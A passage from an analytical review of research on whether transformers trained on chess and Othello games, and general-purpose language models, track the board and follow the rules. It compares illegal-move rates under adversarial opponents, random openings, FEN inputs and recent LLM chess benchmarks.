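A false ending also means different things for the two models. The random games all end under the rules, for example by checkmate, so a model trained on them should predict the end only when the rules require it. Recognising checkmate requires establishing that no legal move exists, which can depend on much of the board. In the Lichess data, 70% of games end early, mostly because a player resigned, usually just after a blunder. A model trained on these games may predict an ending because a person would have resigned, so a false ending is poor evidence that it has lost track of the pieces.

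Resignations can't be the whole explanation, though. The Stockfish games contain none, yet the next-token model trained on them correctly recognised the end in only 25% of test games that finished in checkmate or stalemate, a draw in which the player to move has no legal move. The Lichess model managed 31% and the one trained on 10 million random games 68%. (To count as correct, a model had to predict the end after the final move and nowhere earlier.)

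Many other failures come only after move 150, especially with all-moves training. When the all-moves model trained on 10 million random games faced random moves, it failed in 87.4% of games, but the published breakdown lists illegal moves in only 6.2% and false endings in 5.6%. The paper doesn't explain the other failures, which make up about three quarters of all games. These games lasted 131 moves on average after the 10-move opening, as one would expect if most of them reached move 150 and failed there.

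Balogh and Jelasity take the collapse as a sign that the models have no abstract representation of the board independent of game length. But untrained parameters could also explain it. GPT-2 learns a separate set of numbers for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusts those for places beyond the longest game. A network could compute the board well for 150 moves and still break down once it uses these untrained numbers. Such a network would be unsound, since chess games can last longer than 150 moves, but its failure would not be evidence about how it handled the first 150.

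Game length also distorts the comparison between models, because a model that wins quickly has fewer chances to make an illegal move. Against random moves, the Lichess model's games lasted about 50 moves after the opening and the random-game model's about 107. The Lichess model failed in only a tenth of these games, so most must have ended under the rules, presumably because it checkmated an opponent that was giving its pieces away.

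Against an opponent playing random moves, the large difference between the two models almost disappears if illegal moves are counted per turn instead of per game. The Lichess model made an illegal move in 4.9% of games, with about 25 turns per game, and the random-game model in 9.3%, with about 53. Those are rates of 0.19% and 0.17% per turn, close to the models' error rates on held-out games (0.15% and 0.14%). Random moves by one side therefore did little to make either model play illegally in games no longer than those it was trained on.

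### Keeping games familiar

The oracle looks for errors, so the Lichess model's resistance to it still needs an explanation. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the model's preference for a few good moves keeps its games close to those it was trained on.

To test this, they replaced the familiar openings with random ones that were not in the training data. The oracle's success rate against the Lichess model rose from about 39% to 67% after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. The success rate of random play by White also rose, from 11% to 50% after 60 random moves.

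This rise is strong evidence that the model's reliability depends on where the game starts. It is weaker evidence that unfamiliarity is the cause, because positions after 60 random moves are probably also harder. Kings may have moved away from their pawns, and pieces stand on unusual squares, so a player must watch for more checks and more pieces that can't legally move. Attacking the random-game model from the same positions would show how much of the increase comes from difficulty alone, but the researchers didn't do this. They also classified the failures only for the familiar openings, so some of the 86% may be false endings or games that ran past 150 moves.

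All-moves training tests the explanation better. It uses the same Lichess games but removes the preference for good moves, so nothing steers the model toward the lines that people play. When each model played both sides from familiar openings, the all-moves model made an illegal move in 34% of games and the next-token model in 3%. The all-moves model's games were longer, but its rate of illegal moves per turn was still about eight times as high (0.57% against 0.07%). Yet it was the more accurate model on held-out human games. A preference for good moves evidently does keep a model away from positions it handles badly, as the explanation predicts.

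The Stockfish models show the same pattern, with illegal moves in 38% of such games after all-moves training and 4.5% after next-token training, so the effect isn't limited to human games.

An illegal move in either experiment doesn't show whether the model had the board wrong or had it right and misapplied a rule. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) introduces a benchmark that bears on the first possibility. Models are trained on real games and must predict the exact board after a sequence of legal moves. One test set contains held-out real games and the other contains uniformly random play, so the benchmark can measure how much less accurately a model predicts the board when play is random.

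### Other networks and other ways of choosing moves

To check that the results weren't peculiar to GPT-2, Balogh and Jelasity trained another 24 models of the same size with the architecture of LLaMA, a later family of language models. Among the next-token models, the oracle beat the one trained on 10 million random games 98% of the time and the one trained on the Lichess games 66% of the time. The Lichess model was again harder to break than the random-game model, but it failed considerably more often than its GPT-2 counterpart, which failed in 39% of games. Resistance to the oracle evidently depends on the architecture as well as the training games.

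LLaMA also helps explain GPT-2's collapse in long games, because it represents the distance between two tokens instead of learning an embedding for each position. Most of the LLaMA models' errors came before move 150, and some models, especially those with all-moves training, could keep making legal moves after it. This suggests that GPT-2's collapse comes partly from how it encodes position. Position encoding can't be the full explanation, since many LLaMA models still became less reliable around move 150.

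Sampling made most attacks more successful. In one set of tests, averaged over three runs, the models drew each token from their four most probable options. The oracle's success rate against the Lichess model rose from 39% to 65%. Even when that model chose the moves for both sides, its failure rate rose from 29% to 62%. The oracle's rate against the model trained on 10 million random games barely changed, at 96%. Sampling from the smallest set of options with a combined probability of 90% gave similar results overall.

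Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the oracle finds whole regions where illegal moves are likely, not just isolated positions where one illegal move happens to rank first. The results are consistent with this, but sampling would produce more failures than greedy decoding either way. If a model gives illegal moves a combined 1% of its probability on each turn, sampling has a 33% chance of producing at least one in a 40-turn game, even if greedy decoding would never choose any of them.

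The oracle needs the probabilities for replies to each move it considers, so it can't attack a model that only returns its chosen move. Random play doesn't need this access, but it is a much weaker test. The oracle also checks only a single reply, and an opponent that steered the game towards a difficult position several moves later would probably make the Lichess model play an illegal move more often. The variant that adds up the probabilities of all the illegal replies already raised the success rate from 39% to 48%. The games in which the oracle failed therefore don't establish that the model always plays legally from those openings.

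### What a counterexample proves

With greedy decoding, a model always chooses the same move after the same history, so a single illegal move disproves soundness without a statistical estimate. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) released all 48 models in *chess-models*, so other researchers can look for their own counterexamples.

The attacks therefore refute the claim that these networks behave correctly after every legal history, but not the weaker claim that a network keeps information about the board and uses it to choose moves. Even the highest success rates are compatible with quite reliable behaviour on each turn. In the attack with a 97% success rate, the model took about 26 turns per game, so it failed on only about 4% of its turns, counting false endings as failures.

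That 96% doesn't prove that the network models the board either. The attack success rate can't distinguish a network that relies on local rules of thumb from one that computes the board with occasional mistakes, because a determined opponent would eventually provoke an illegal move from both.

A program that plays the board game Go can receive complete information about the board and still make errors that an opponent can provoke in every game. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes an opponent that won all 1,000 of its games against a version of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo receives the current board as input on every turn, so errors in tracking the stones can't explain these losses. The parallel with provoking illegal moves is limited, because KataGo's errors were legal moves that lost the game.

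A model that had learned the exact rules and applied them to an exact board would never make an illegal move after a legal sequence of moves, so the counterexamples rule out that explanation of near-perfect legality. Balogh and Jelasity conclude from the tests with random openings that the Lichess model doesn't capture the true abstract rules. That is right if "capture" means exact recovery, but a model with an approximate board and approximate rules would produce the same results.

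### Whether random games teach the rules better

The Othello results of Li and colleagues and of Vafa and colleagues suggested that models learn the rules better from random games than from games by strong players. The chess results don't show a general advantage for random games. With half a million training games, legal-move accuracy was about 96.3% for random games and 96.4% for curated ones. With the largest datasets, accuracy was again almost equal, and the oracle provoked an illegal move more often from the model trained on random games.

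The next-token model trained on the 8 million Stockfish games resisted the variant oracle in 36% of games, and the random-game model in fewer than 1%. The amount of training data doesn't explain this difference, because the 10 million random games contain about 970 million moves and the Stockfish games only about 640 million.

Part of the difference probably comes from greedy decoding, which always plays the move the model rates most probable. In a position with 30 legal moves, a model that has learned random play perfectly gives each a probability of about 3%, so a small error could make an illegal move the most probable. A model trained on human games might give the most popular move 40%, and an illegal move would need more than that to be chosen. This model can make larger errors about the rules without playing an illegal move, so its lower failure rate doesn't mean it knows the rules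 better.

The answer also depends on whether learning "the rules" means completeness or soundness. Chess models trained on random games had an advantage in completeness but not in soundness under greedy decoding, which was lower for the largest random dataset than for the two large curated ones.

The chess results also suggest that detours could have broken the Othello championship model so easily in large part because it learned from only about 112,000 games, and not because of the skill of the people who played them. Among the next-token chess models trained on curated games, random play by White provoked an illegal move in 82% of games with 500,000 training games, 15% with 8 million and 11% with 16 million. However, the datasets differ in quality as well as size, and Othello is a different game.

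In chess, random openings exposed weaknesses that familiar ones had hidden, but skilled play can also expose mistakes that random play misses. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examines a game simulator that a language model wrote as computer code. In 2,000 random games, 8,156 checks found no mistakes in the simulator. When a competent player's game replaced one of the 2,000, the checks found four mistakes, because skilled play reached a part of the game that random play had missed. A targeted search found mistakes after only 17 states. To compare training on random games with training on curated ones, researchers would need to test both kinds of model from both kinds of position and count illegal moves separately from false endings.

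## Unusual positions and rarely used rules

An opponent can steer a game towards the positions a model handles worst. In ordinary games those positions may be so rare that they hardly affect legal-move accuracy, which weights each kind of position by how often it occurs.

### How an average hides a missing rule

Suppose we sort the test positions into kinds. If kind i makes up a share w_i of the positions, and the model's top move is legal in a share a_i of them, then

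legal-move accuracy = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + w3·a3 + ...

Now take a rule that matters in 0.1% of positions, in the sense that a model ignoring the rule would make an illegal move there. A model that always breaks this rule and plays legally everywhere else scores

0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 99.9%.

Suppose a model hasn't learned a rule that matters in one of every 1,000 positions, and makes an illegal move whenever the rule matters. It will make about ten illegal moves in 10,000 positions. A second model that has learned every rule but makes an illegal move at random once in 1,000 positions will get about the same score. To tell them apart, a researcher has to test the positions where the rule matters separately, and a random sample of 1,000 positions has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

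By the same equation, if overall accuracy is A, accuracy on a kind of position that makes up a share w of all positions is at least 1 − (1 − A)/w. Balogh and Jelasity's next-token Lichess model scored 99.85% overall, so its accuracy must be at least 85% on any kind that makes up 1% of positions. For kinds that make up 0.15% or less, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

One of their other models is close to the invented example. After all-moves training on the Millionbase games, it made legal moves 96.71% of the time, but it failed to recognise the end of any of 11,000 games that finished in checkmate or stalemate. It also never predicted an ending too early against an opponent playing random moves, so it had probably learned never to predict one. Many of the human training games stop before checkmate, which left few examples to learn from.

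### Situations that seldom decide a move

After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1c4 f8c5 e1f1 a7a6 f1e1 a6a5, White can no longer castle with e1g1 because the king has moved, even though it is back on e1. A transcript model could get this right without representing the board by checking whether any move from e1 has appeared, so obeying a rare rule isn't always evidence of board tracking.

En passant lets a pawn capture an opposing pawn that has just advanced two squares, as if that pawn had advanced only one. After e2e4 a7a6 e4e5 d7d5, White can play e5d6, which removes the pawn on d5. The capture is legal only on the next move, as Lichess' *Frequently Asked Questions* explain, so a model can go wrong by capturing too late. It can also go wrong after a correct capture, because the notation doesn't show that d5 is now empty.

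In a double check, two pieces attack the king at once, and only a king move is legal. Suppose White has a queen on e2 and a knight on e4, Black's king is on e8, and no other piece stands between the queen and the king. If the knight moves to f6, both pieces give check. A black pawn on g7 could normally capture the knight, but the queen would still be giving check. A model that had learned "capture the checking piece" would play an illegal move.

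Underpromotion, promoting a pawn to a piece other than a queen, is the only case here with published frequencies, although they come from users' own counts on chess forums. The Chess.com post *underpromotion statistics* covers 14.0 million games played in one month by players rated above 2000. A pawn promoted in 14.9% of the games, and 1.1% of the promotions were underpromotions. Only 1,081 of those were justified according to Stockfish, or about one in 13,000 games. A Lichess post, *The prevalence of underpromotion to rook or bishop*, counts 5,035 games with a promotion to a bishop among 10.7 million, or about one in 2,100.

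Always promoting to a queen never makes a model's move illegal, because whenever one promotion is legal, all four are. A model that hasn't learned underpromotion would therefore score lower on completeness but not on top-1 legality. This gap could lead to illegal moves only after another player has underpromoted, when the model might move the new knight as if it were a queen.

Pinned pieces are far more common, but a position with a pin tests the rule only if a model that ignored the pin would be likely to move the pinned piece illegally.

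### Error rates for particular situations

The most detailed published breakdown is for the chess model that Toshniwal and colleagues trained on 200,000 games. It gives the number of predictions that were illegal only because they left the player's own king open to capture.

| Situation | Piece the player moved | Another piece with a legal move |
|---|---|---|
| In check, king moves | 1 of 27 | 2 of 20 |
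| In check, another piece moves | 7 of 26 | 16 of 33 |
| Not in check, king moves | 4 of 101 | 31 of 296 |
| Not in check, another piece moves | 0 of 835 | 0 of 619 |

In the easier version of the test, 84% of the prompts belong to the last row, where the model made no such errors. The overall failure rate is therefore lower than the 27% in the second row, although that figure is imprecise because it comes from only 26 cases.

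The researchers only supplied starting squares from which a legal move existed. A pinned knight never has one, so it could not appear in the test. The zeros in the last row therefore don't show that the model handles pins perfectly, even though moving a pinned piece is the usual way to expose a king without moving the king itself. The same restriction keeps double checks out of the second row. The researchers also left out pawns, and with them en passant and promotion.

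When the prompt was a randomly chosen piece, moves that ran into another piece were concentrated among long-range pieces. The model made this error with 17 of 267 rooks but only 1 of 131 knights, which can jump. The obstructed moves were also longer on average than the legal ones, as expected, because a longer path gives a model more squares to get wrong.

Balogh and Jelasity sorted the failures that their opponents provoked into seven types. Two were always among the most common: choosing a piece that can't legally move, and a mixed group that includes jumping over pieces, invalid castling, incorrect promotion and moving a king next to the other king. Because the group combines these errors, there is no separate rate for castling or promotion.

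They also recorded which pieces the models moved illegally. Models trained on random games, or with all-moves training, mostly made illegal king moves. Next-token models trained on the large curated datasets mostly made illegal pawn moves. This might reflect the pawn's many special rules, but the counts don't show how often each piece came up, and the opponents chose the positions to provoke illegal moves. Neither study reports how often a model breaks the rules on en passant or double check when those rules apply.

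### The middle of a random Othello game

Positions can also differ by stage of the game. On random games, the championship Othello model's moves were legal 95% of the time on average, but only 88% of the time after 15 moves. Rohekar and colleagues cut the same 1,000 games at every length, so a harder batch of games can't explain the drop. With that many games, chance would usually shift the figure by only about a percentage point.

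The cause of the mid-game dip in accuracy is less clear. Rohekar and colleagues checked that runs of two to six moves from the random games occurred in the training data at clearly different rates from runs in real games, so the test sequences were unfamiliar. But they plotted accuracy by stage of the game only for random games. The middle of an Othello game may be hard in itself, and then the same model's accuracy would also dip there on championship games. Comparing the two curves would show how much of the 12% error rate comes from unfamiliarity.

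### A chess model tested on boards it never saw in training

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) present contrary evidence in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to copy Stockfish's best move in about 525 million positions from Lichess games. Its input is a FEN, without the moves that led to the position. They didn't filter out illegal moves when they tested it.

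Before training, they removed every position that only a promotion could have produced. In these positions, a player had either more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, such as three white queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They made up less than half a percent of the data. The model was then tested on such positions and on some much stranger ones.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
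|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-colour bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-colour bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Starting positions shuffled without Chess960's restrictions | 97.0% | 22.8% |
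| White king, 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the model has learned rules it can apply to new arrangements. The results for game positions with extra pieces support this, because the model had never seen such a board and still played legally 97% of the time. However, these boards come from real games and may look quite ordinary apart from the promoted piece.

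The Chess960 starting positions are much weaker evidence. Any pawn can advance one or two squares whatever stands behind it, so a model that always played d2d4 would score 100%. By the published move counts, the model played such a pawn move in 851 of the 959 positions and a legal knight move in 74, which leaves 34 illegal moves. The shuffled pieces affected legality only when the model tried something other than a pawn advance, and 31% of those moves were illegal.

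All four illegal moves in the unusual puzzles involved pinned pieces. The model made an illegal move in 1.2% of the 342 puzzles that contained a pin and in none of the others. In one case, Black's queen could have given checkmate on g2, but moving it exposed Black's own king to the white queen on b3. The model evidently played the illegal move because it would otherwise have won the game. The 1.2% rate understates how often the model fails when the pinned piece matters, since in many of the 342 puzzles the best move presumably had nothing to do with that piece.

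The boards full of knights and rooks show a different weakness. Black has only a king, so White can't be in check or have pinned pieces, and mainly has to move each piece correctly and avoid its own pieces. The rules are easier to follow than in an ordinary position, yet almost one move in ten was illegal. The strangeness of the board alone seems to cause these errors.

### Whole games of Chess960 and Horde

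The model also played complete games. In Chess960, Stockfish made the first ten moves for each side, so the model took over after the opening. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them.

| Variant | Legal moves | Score against five weakened engines | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.92% | 61% | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 36% | 1571 |
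| Horde | 95.96% | 15% | 1178 |

If errors were independent, a model making 40 moves per game would make at least one illegal move in about 3% of standard games, 23% of Chess960 games and 81% of Horde games. In Horde, the model was less accurate as White (94.74%) than as Black (97.18%), although White has no king to protect. One possible reason is that White's pawns block one another, which makes many plausible-looking moves illegal.

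In Chess960, the model fell from third place to fifth among six players in the engine tournament, but its Lichess rating hardly changed. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in Chess960 as in standard chess, while people rely on memorised openings, which no longer help when the pieces are shuffled.

They also suggest that promotions may explain why the model made some illegal moves in standard games, where 0.29% of the boards it faced were of the kinds removed from training. The test results make promotions unlikely to be the main cause. If about 2.6% of moves on those boards are illegal, they account for roughly a tenth of the 0.08% error rate. The other errors probably came from ordinary-looking positions. The model's perfect scores on 2,000 ordinary test positions are compatible with this, because a model with an error rate of 0.08%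 has about a one-in-five chance of getting them all right.

### Whether being given the board explains the difference

A FEN shows the board, the castling rights and whether an en passant capture is available, so an unusual history can't lead a model that reads it to the wrong board. Transcript models lack this protection, and random openings more than doubled the best attack's success rate against the Lichess model.

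The FEN leaves out earlier positions, so the model can't detect that a position is repeating. This is a clear weakness because players can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time. The model drew 41% of its fastest standard games on Lichess. Repeating a position is legal, so this weakness doesn't lower the model's legality score.

Receiving the board as input plausibly explains some of the FEN model's success, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show how much. The FEN model has three times as many parameters as Balogh and Jelasity's models and learned from Stockfish's choices instead of people's. The studies also tested different unusual positions. A transcript model could not take the Chess960 or Horde tests, because a list of moves doesn't give the starting arrangement. Also, no opponent searched for the FEN model's errors.

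The contrast is also smaller than it appears. The FEN model's 99.92% in standard games is close to the 99.85% that the Lichess transcript model scored on held-out games. The FEN model had the correct board in its input when it moved a piece illegally on a board full of knights. A transcript model's illegal move in a strange position therefore need not mean that it has tracked the pieces incorrectly.

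To separate errors in tracking the board from errors in applying the rules, researchers could train two networks of the same size on the same games, one with transcripts and one with FENs, and test both on the same positions reached by random moves. If the networks failed equally often, the difficulty would lie mainly in applying the rules to unfamiliar boards. If the transcript network failed much more often, that would point to board tracking.

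## Illegal-move rates of general-purpose language models

The transcript and FEN networks discussed so far learned only from games. General-purpose language models learn from text of all kinds, including some chess games, and researchers have tested them with transcripts, FENs and drawn boards. Published illegal-move rates range from well under 0.1% to over 95%, partly because some models follow the rules more reliably than others, and partly because tests differ in what they show the model and how they score an answer that isn't a move.

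### A completion model that could play

ChatGPT made many blunders and illegal moves when people had it play chess soon after its release in late 2022, according to The Spectator's *LLM chess*. In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model. Completion models continue the text they receive, whereas chat models such as GPT-4 are further trained to answer messages. On the day of its release, Slatton (2023) reported on Twitter that the new model played at around 1800 Elo and had never attempted an illegal move. He had earlier failed to get GPT-4 to play.

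A few days later, *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) described a program that let anyone play the model on Lichess. The prompt looked like an ordinary game file, with a few header lines naming Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, rated 2900 and 2800, followed by the moves so far. The program played whatever move the model wrote next. The model made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand, while GPT-4 couldn't finish a game against Carlini without making several.

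The closest the model came to an illegal move resulted from the prompt's formatting, not the position on the board. A colleague of Carlini's castled kingside, which is written O-O, and the prompt had no space after the move. The model continued with -O, turning the opponent's move into O-O-O, the notation for castling queenside, instead of replying with a move of its own.

Carlini concluded, without evidence from inside the network, that the model must somehow maintain a "world model" of the board in its activations. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), also without such evidence, assumed that a language model has no concept of board state and treated this model's success as the one surprise among many expected failures.

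Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, ran the largest of these early tests, with 878 games on a budget of $100. The models had to answer in five or six tokens, which left no room for written reasoning. A game counted as illegal if the model gave even one answer that the program couldn't play, with no second attempts. The table covers only the games against Stockfish, set to strengths between about 1300 and 2000.

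| Model | Type | Games | Games with an illegal answer | Illegal share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Completion | 439 | 16% | 0.30% |
| gpt-4 | Chat | 94 | 32% | 0.66% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat | 30 | 93% | – |
| text-davinci-003 | Completion | 52 | 98% | – |

Acher estimated gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating at about 1750 Elo, well above the small models trained on game transcripts by Karvonen and by Zhang and colleagues. Acher's estimate for gpt-4 was about 1300 Elo, counting illegal answers as losses.

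### Most of the illegal answers were not moves

The 16% in the first row represents 70 games. In 53 of them, the model wrote "1-0" or the start of it, the notation for a win by White. In six it promoted a pawn without naming the new piece, and in five it began a comment. Only six games contained a move that broke the rules, such as moving a pinned piece or jumping over another one. Those six games are 1.4% of all games, and the six illegal moves are 0.026% of the model's 23,066 moves.

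The "1-0" answers resemble the false endings that Balogh and Jelasity recorded in their Lichess models. All but one came when the model was playing Black, usually in a position that a person would have resigned. Stockfish found a forced checkmate in 19 of the 48 games that Acher analysed and an advantage of more than five pawns in another 25.

The prompt probably encouraged these answers as well. Its header listed the result as 1-0, so the model was continuing a game that White was supposed to win. Acher tried different player names and ratings and found no clear effect on legality, but the alternative header also listed the result as 1-0. Carlini's header listed a draw. At Acher's full rate of 0.30%, 3,000 moves should contain about nine illegal answers, but Carlini saw none. At 0.026%, they should contain about one, which fits Carlini's record much better.

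Sorting the answers also changes the comparison with gpt-4. By the share of games with any illegal answer, gpt-4 was twice as unreliable. But nearly all of its 30 illegal answers were real moves that the rules forbade, so by that measure it was more than twenty times as unreliable. (Acher's program had already repaired gpt-4's incomplete promotions, so its count was free of one common format error.)

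A raw illegal-move rate can overstate how often strange positions confuse a model. Against an opponent playing random moves, the completion model gave an illegal answer in 16 of 61 games (26%), but 13 of those answers were promotions missing the letter for the new piece, and the other three were comments. A random opponent gives away so many pieces that the model promoted pawns more often, which gave it more chances to leave out the letter.

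Acher also started 73 games with ten random moves, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made an illegal move in two of them. This share is slightly higher than in ordinary games, but two cases are too few to establish a difference.

Carlini found a much clearer effect of unusual histories on the quality of play. He gave the model puzzles from Lichess games, with the moves that had led to each position, and then repeated the test with a different legal history that reached the same board. These substitute histories were full of absurd moves, and the model solved only half as many puzzles. Carlini suggests that the model may have been imitating weak players, or that the unusual history may have disrupted its representation of the board. Karvonen later considered the same two explanations for the effect of random openings.

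The puzzle results can't separate the two explanations because illegal moves and bad legal moves both counted as failures. The model seldom made an illegal move after Acher's random openings, which gives some support to imitation. Carlini also saw the model imitate a bad opening. When White moved the king out on the second move, a well-known joke, the model did the same with Black's king, as people who recognise the joke often do.

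### Why the chat models failed

Slatton and Acher both attributed the chat models' failures to chat training. Acher called his results the first solid evidence that such training makes a GPT model worse at a well-defined task. But gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct differ in much more than chat training, and Acher had to prompt them differently. The results for text-davinci-003 also suggest that chat training is not the whole explanation. This completion model received the same kind of prompt as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but its games lasted only 12 moves on average before an illegal move or, in one case, a defeat.

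Differences in training data might explain that failure. OpenAI has stated that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess transcripts, all from games between players rated 1800 or higher. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, suggests that this is why only OpenAI's models had by then shown any talent for chess. OpenAI has not said what gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on, although a similar collection would be consistent with its rating. But GPT-4 was trained on these games and still made illegal moves in a third of Acher's tests, so training data can't be a sufficient explanation either.

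The best evidence concerns prompt format, because researchers can change it while keeping the model fixed. The LessWrong study *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* fine-tuned the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo on chess in two formats. One presented the game so far as a single block of moves, and the other split the same moves into alternating user and assistant messages. The model played much better with the single block.

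The blogger Dynomight reached a similar conclusion in November 2024. In initial tests against Stockfish on its lowest setting, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did far better than a dozen other models. Willison reports that Dynomight then got the chat model GPT-4o to play almost as well by showing it three examples and having it repeat the whole game before giving its next move. Even adding a space to the end of the prompt made the open models play much worse.

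Dynomight's first results provide little evidence about legality, because OpenAI's models had up to ten attempts at each move and, if those failed, the program chose a random legal one. But the sensitivity to format matters for any test of this kind. If adding three examples turns a bad player into a decent one, the network already had much of the ability it needed, and its earlier failures were poor evidence that it lacked a representation of the board. A low illegal-move rate is harder to dismiss, because a helpful format can't supply a piece's position when that position can only be worked out from the moves.

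### What the later benchmarks show the models

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 cover many more models, but most don't require a model to work out the board from a transcript. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) had 13 models play one another in over 800 games. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models against an opponent that moves at random, and the best of them against a chess program. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested models on single moves in 1,500 positions.

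| Study | What the model receives | Legal moves listed | Treatment of failed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acher | Transcript with a header, or moves as chat messages | No | One attempt; unreadable answers count as illegal |
| Liu and colleagues | FEN and the last ten moves; in one mode, the move history alone | For most models | Unreadable answers and illegal moves have separate rates |
| Kolasani and colleagues | Drawn board on request, no history | On request | Three attempts at each step; any kind of invalid action can lose the game |
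| Pleiss and colleagues | FEN | No | One attempt; unreadable answers count as illegal |

Illegal-move rates from different rows of this table are not comparable. Retries alone can hide most illegal moves, as they could in the games that Zhang and colleagues ran.

### What a list of legal moves takes away

In the tests by Kolasani and colleagues, a model could ask for a list of legal moves on any turn. A player who always picks from that list can't make an illegal move, however little that player knows about chess. Qwen2.5-Max never lost a game through an invalid action, but it won none of its 30 games against random play. It drew 97% of them, and its games averaged 197 turns out of a possible 200, counting both players. GPT-4o was similar, with no invalid-action losses, 90% draws and a single win. The lack of invalid-action losses shows that both models could follow the procedure, but it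 is almost no evidence of whether they could tell what was on the board.

Even with this help, other models often broke the test's procedure, either by making three invalid attempts at one step or by using up ten steps without moving. Models without special training in step-by-step reasoning lost an average of 71.9% of their games this way and only 2.8% by checkmate. Reasoning models lost an average of 24.4% this way and none by checkmate. These averages leave out more than ten models that lost every game, often for the same reason.

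Liu and colleagues gave most of their models the list of legal moves because those models couldn't play effectively without it. Several still made illegal moves at elevated rates, and the researchers flag rates above 5% as concerning. A model that chooses an illegal move when the legal ones are in the prompt has failed to copy or to follow an instruction, rather than lost track of the pieces. A list may also make play worse, as Dynomight found in the second round of tests, perhaps because it shows the model every terrible move alongside the good ones.

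A separate exercise in ChessArena comes closer to testing whether models know the rules. The researchers showed each model a board and asked which piece stood on a given square and what all its legal moves were. In some questions the square was empty or held a piece of the side not to move, so the correct answer was that there were no legal moves. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were almost perfect. The exercise tests a limited form of completeness, which a single move in a game cannot do, but it has only 200 questions and supplies the board position.

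DeepSeek-R1 lost 60% of its games in LLM CHESS through invalid actions. In another study, it listed a piece's legal moves almost without error, so it probably didn't lose that many games because it didn't know the rules. The two studies used different prompts and may have used different versions of the model, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the failure came from difficulty handling a long exchange of commands.

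Playing-strength ratings from these benchmarks are also hard to compare. Kolasani and colleagues estimated o3 at its low reasoning setting at 758 Elo, based on games against the chess program Dragon. That was the highest rating in their study, but it is about 1,000 points below Acher's figure for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 model. The two ratings come from different pools of opponents, and o3 played without any game history and lost points for technical failures such as timeouts. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much better gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct tracked the board.

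### From famous openings to random boards

Pleiss and colleagues wanted to know how far the models depend on positions like those in their training data, which the companies don't publish. They used a database of about 2.7 million games between strong players as a substitute and built three sets of 500 positions:

- Known openings, each of which occurs in at least 1,000 games in the database.
- Random openings, reached by ten random legal moves from each side and absent from the database.
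- Random boards, with both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on squares chosen by chance.

Each model received a chess position in FEN notation and had to return its move in two notations with a short justification. Most models ran with as little reasoning as their providers allowed. The table shows the share of illegal answers.

| Model | Known openings | Random openings | Random boards |
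|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |

The GPT figures are for moves the models wrote in coordinates, such as e2e4, while the Gemini and Claude figures are for moves in standard notation. The newest model here is Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so these rates don't cover models released since then.

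Pleiss and colleagues regard the rise in illegal-move rates on less familiar boards as their most robust evidence that the models fail to generalise. They argue that the rules are the same in every position, so a player who has learned them might need longer on a strange board but shouldn't break them more often. They cite an experiment in which people detected checks with an error rate below 1% even when unfamiliar letters replaced the piece symbols. However, nobody has tested people on these boards.

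The argument leaves out how often each rule matters. The player to move is in check in 0.4% of the known openings and 3.4% of the random ones, but in 54% of the random boards. A model that always made an illegal move when in check, and never otherwise, would have illegal-move rates of 0.4%, 3.4% and 54%. Gemini's actual rates aren't far from these. One poorly learned rule could therefore produce a steep rise without any general failure on unfamiliar boards.

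In the paper's breakdown, positions with a check account for between 57% and 97% of a model's illegal moves on random boards. Toshniwal and colleagues' small chess network also had trouble with checks. But even among positions without a check, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate rose from 32.7% in random openings to 51.7% on random boards, and the other models' rates rose too.

Answer format also affected these results. Claude was the only model with a strict limit on answer length (1,024 tokens), and it reached that limit on 40% of the random boards. Each time, it had started reasoning in prose instead of returning the short structured answer the prompt required. Excluding these answers lowers its illegal-move rate on random boards from 72.0% to 54.3%. Neither figure is a reliable estimate, because Claude may have written at length mainly when a position was hard.

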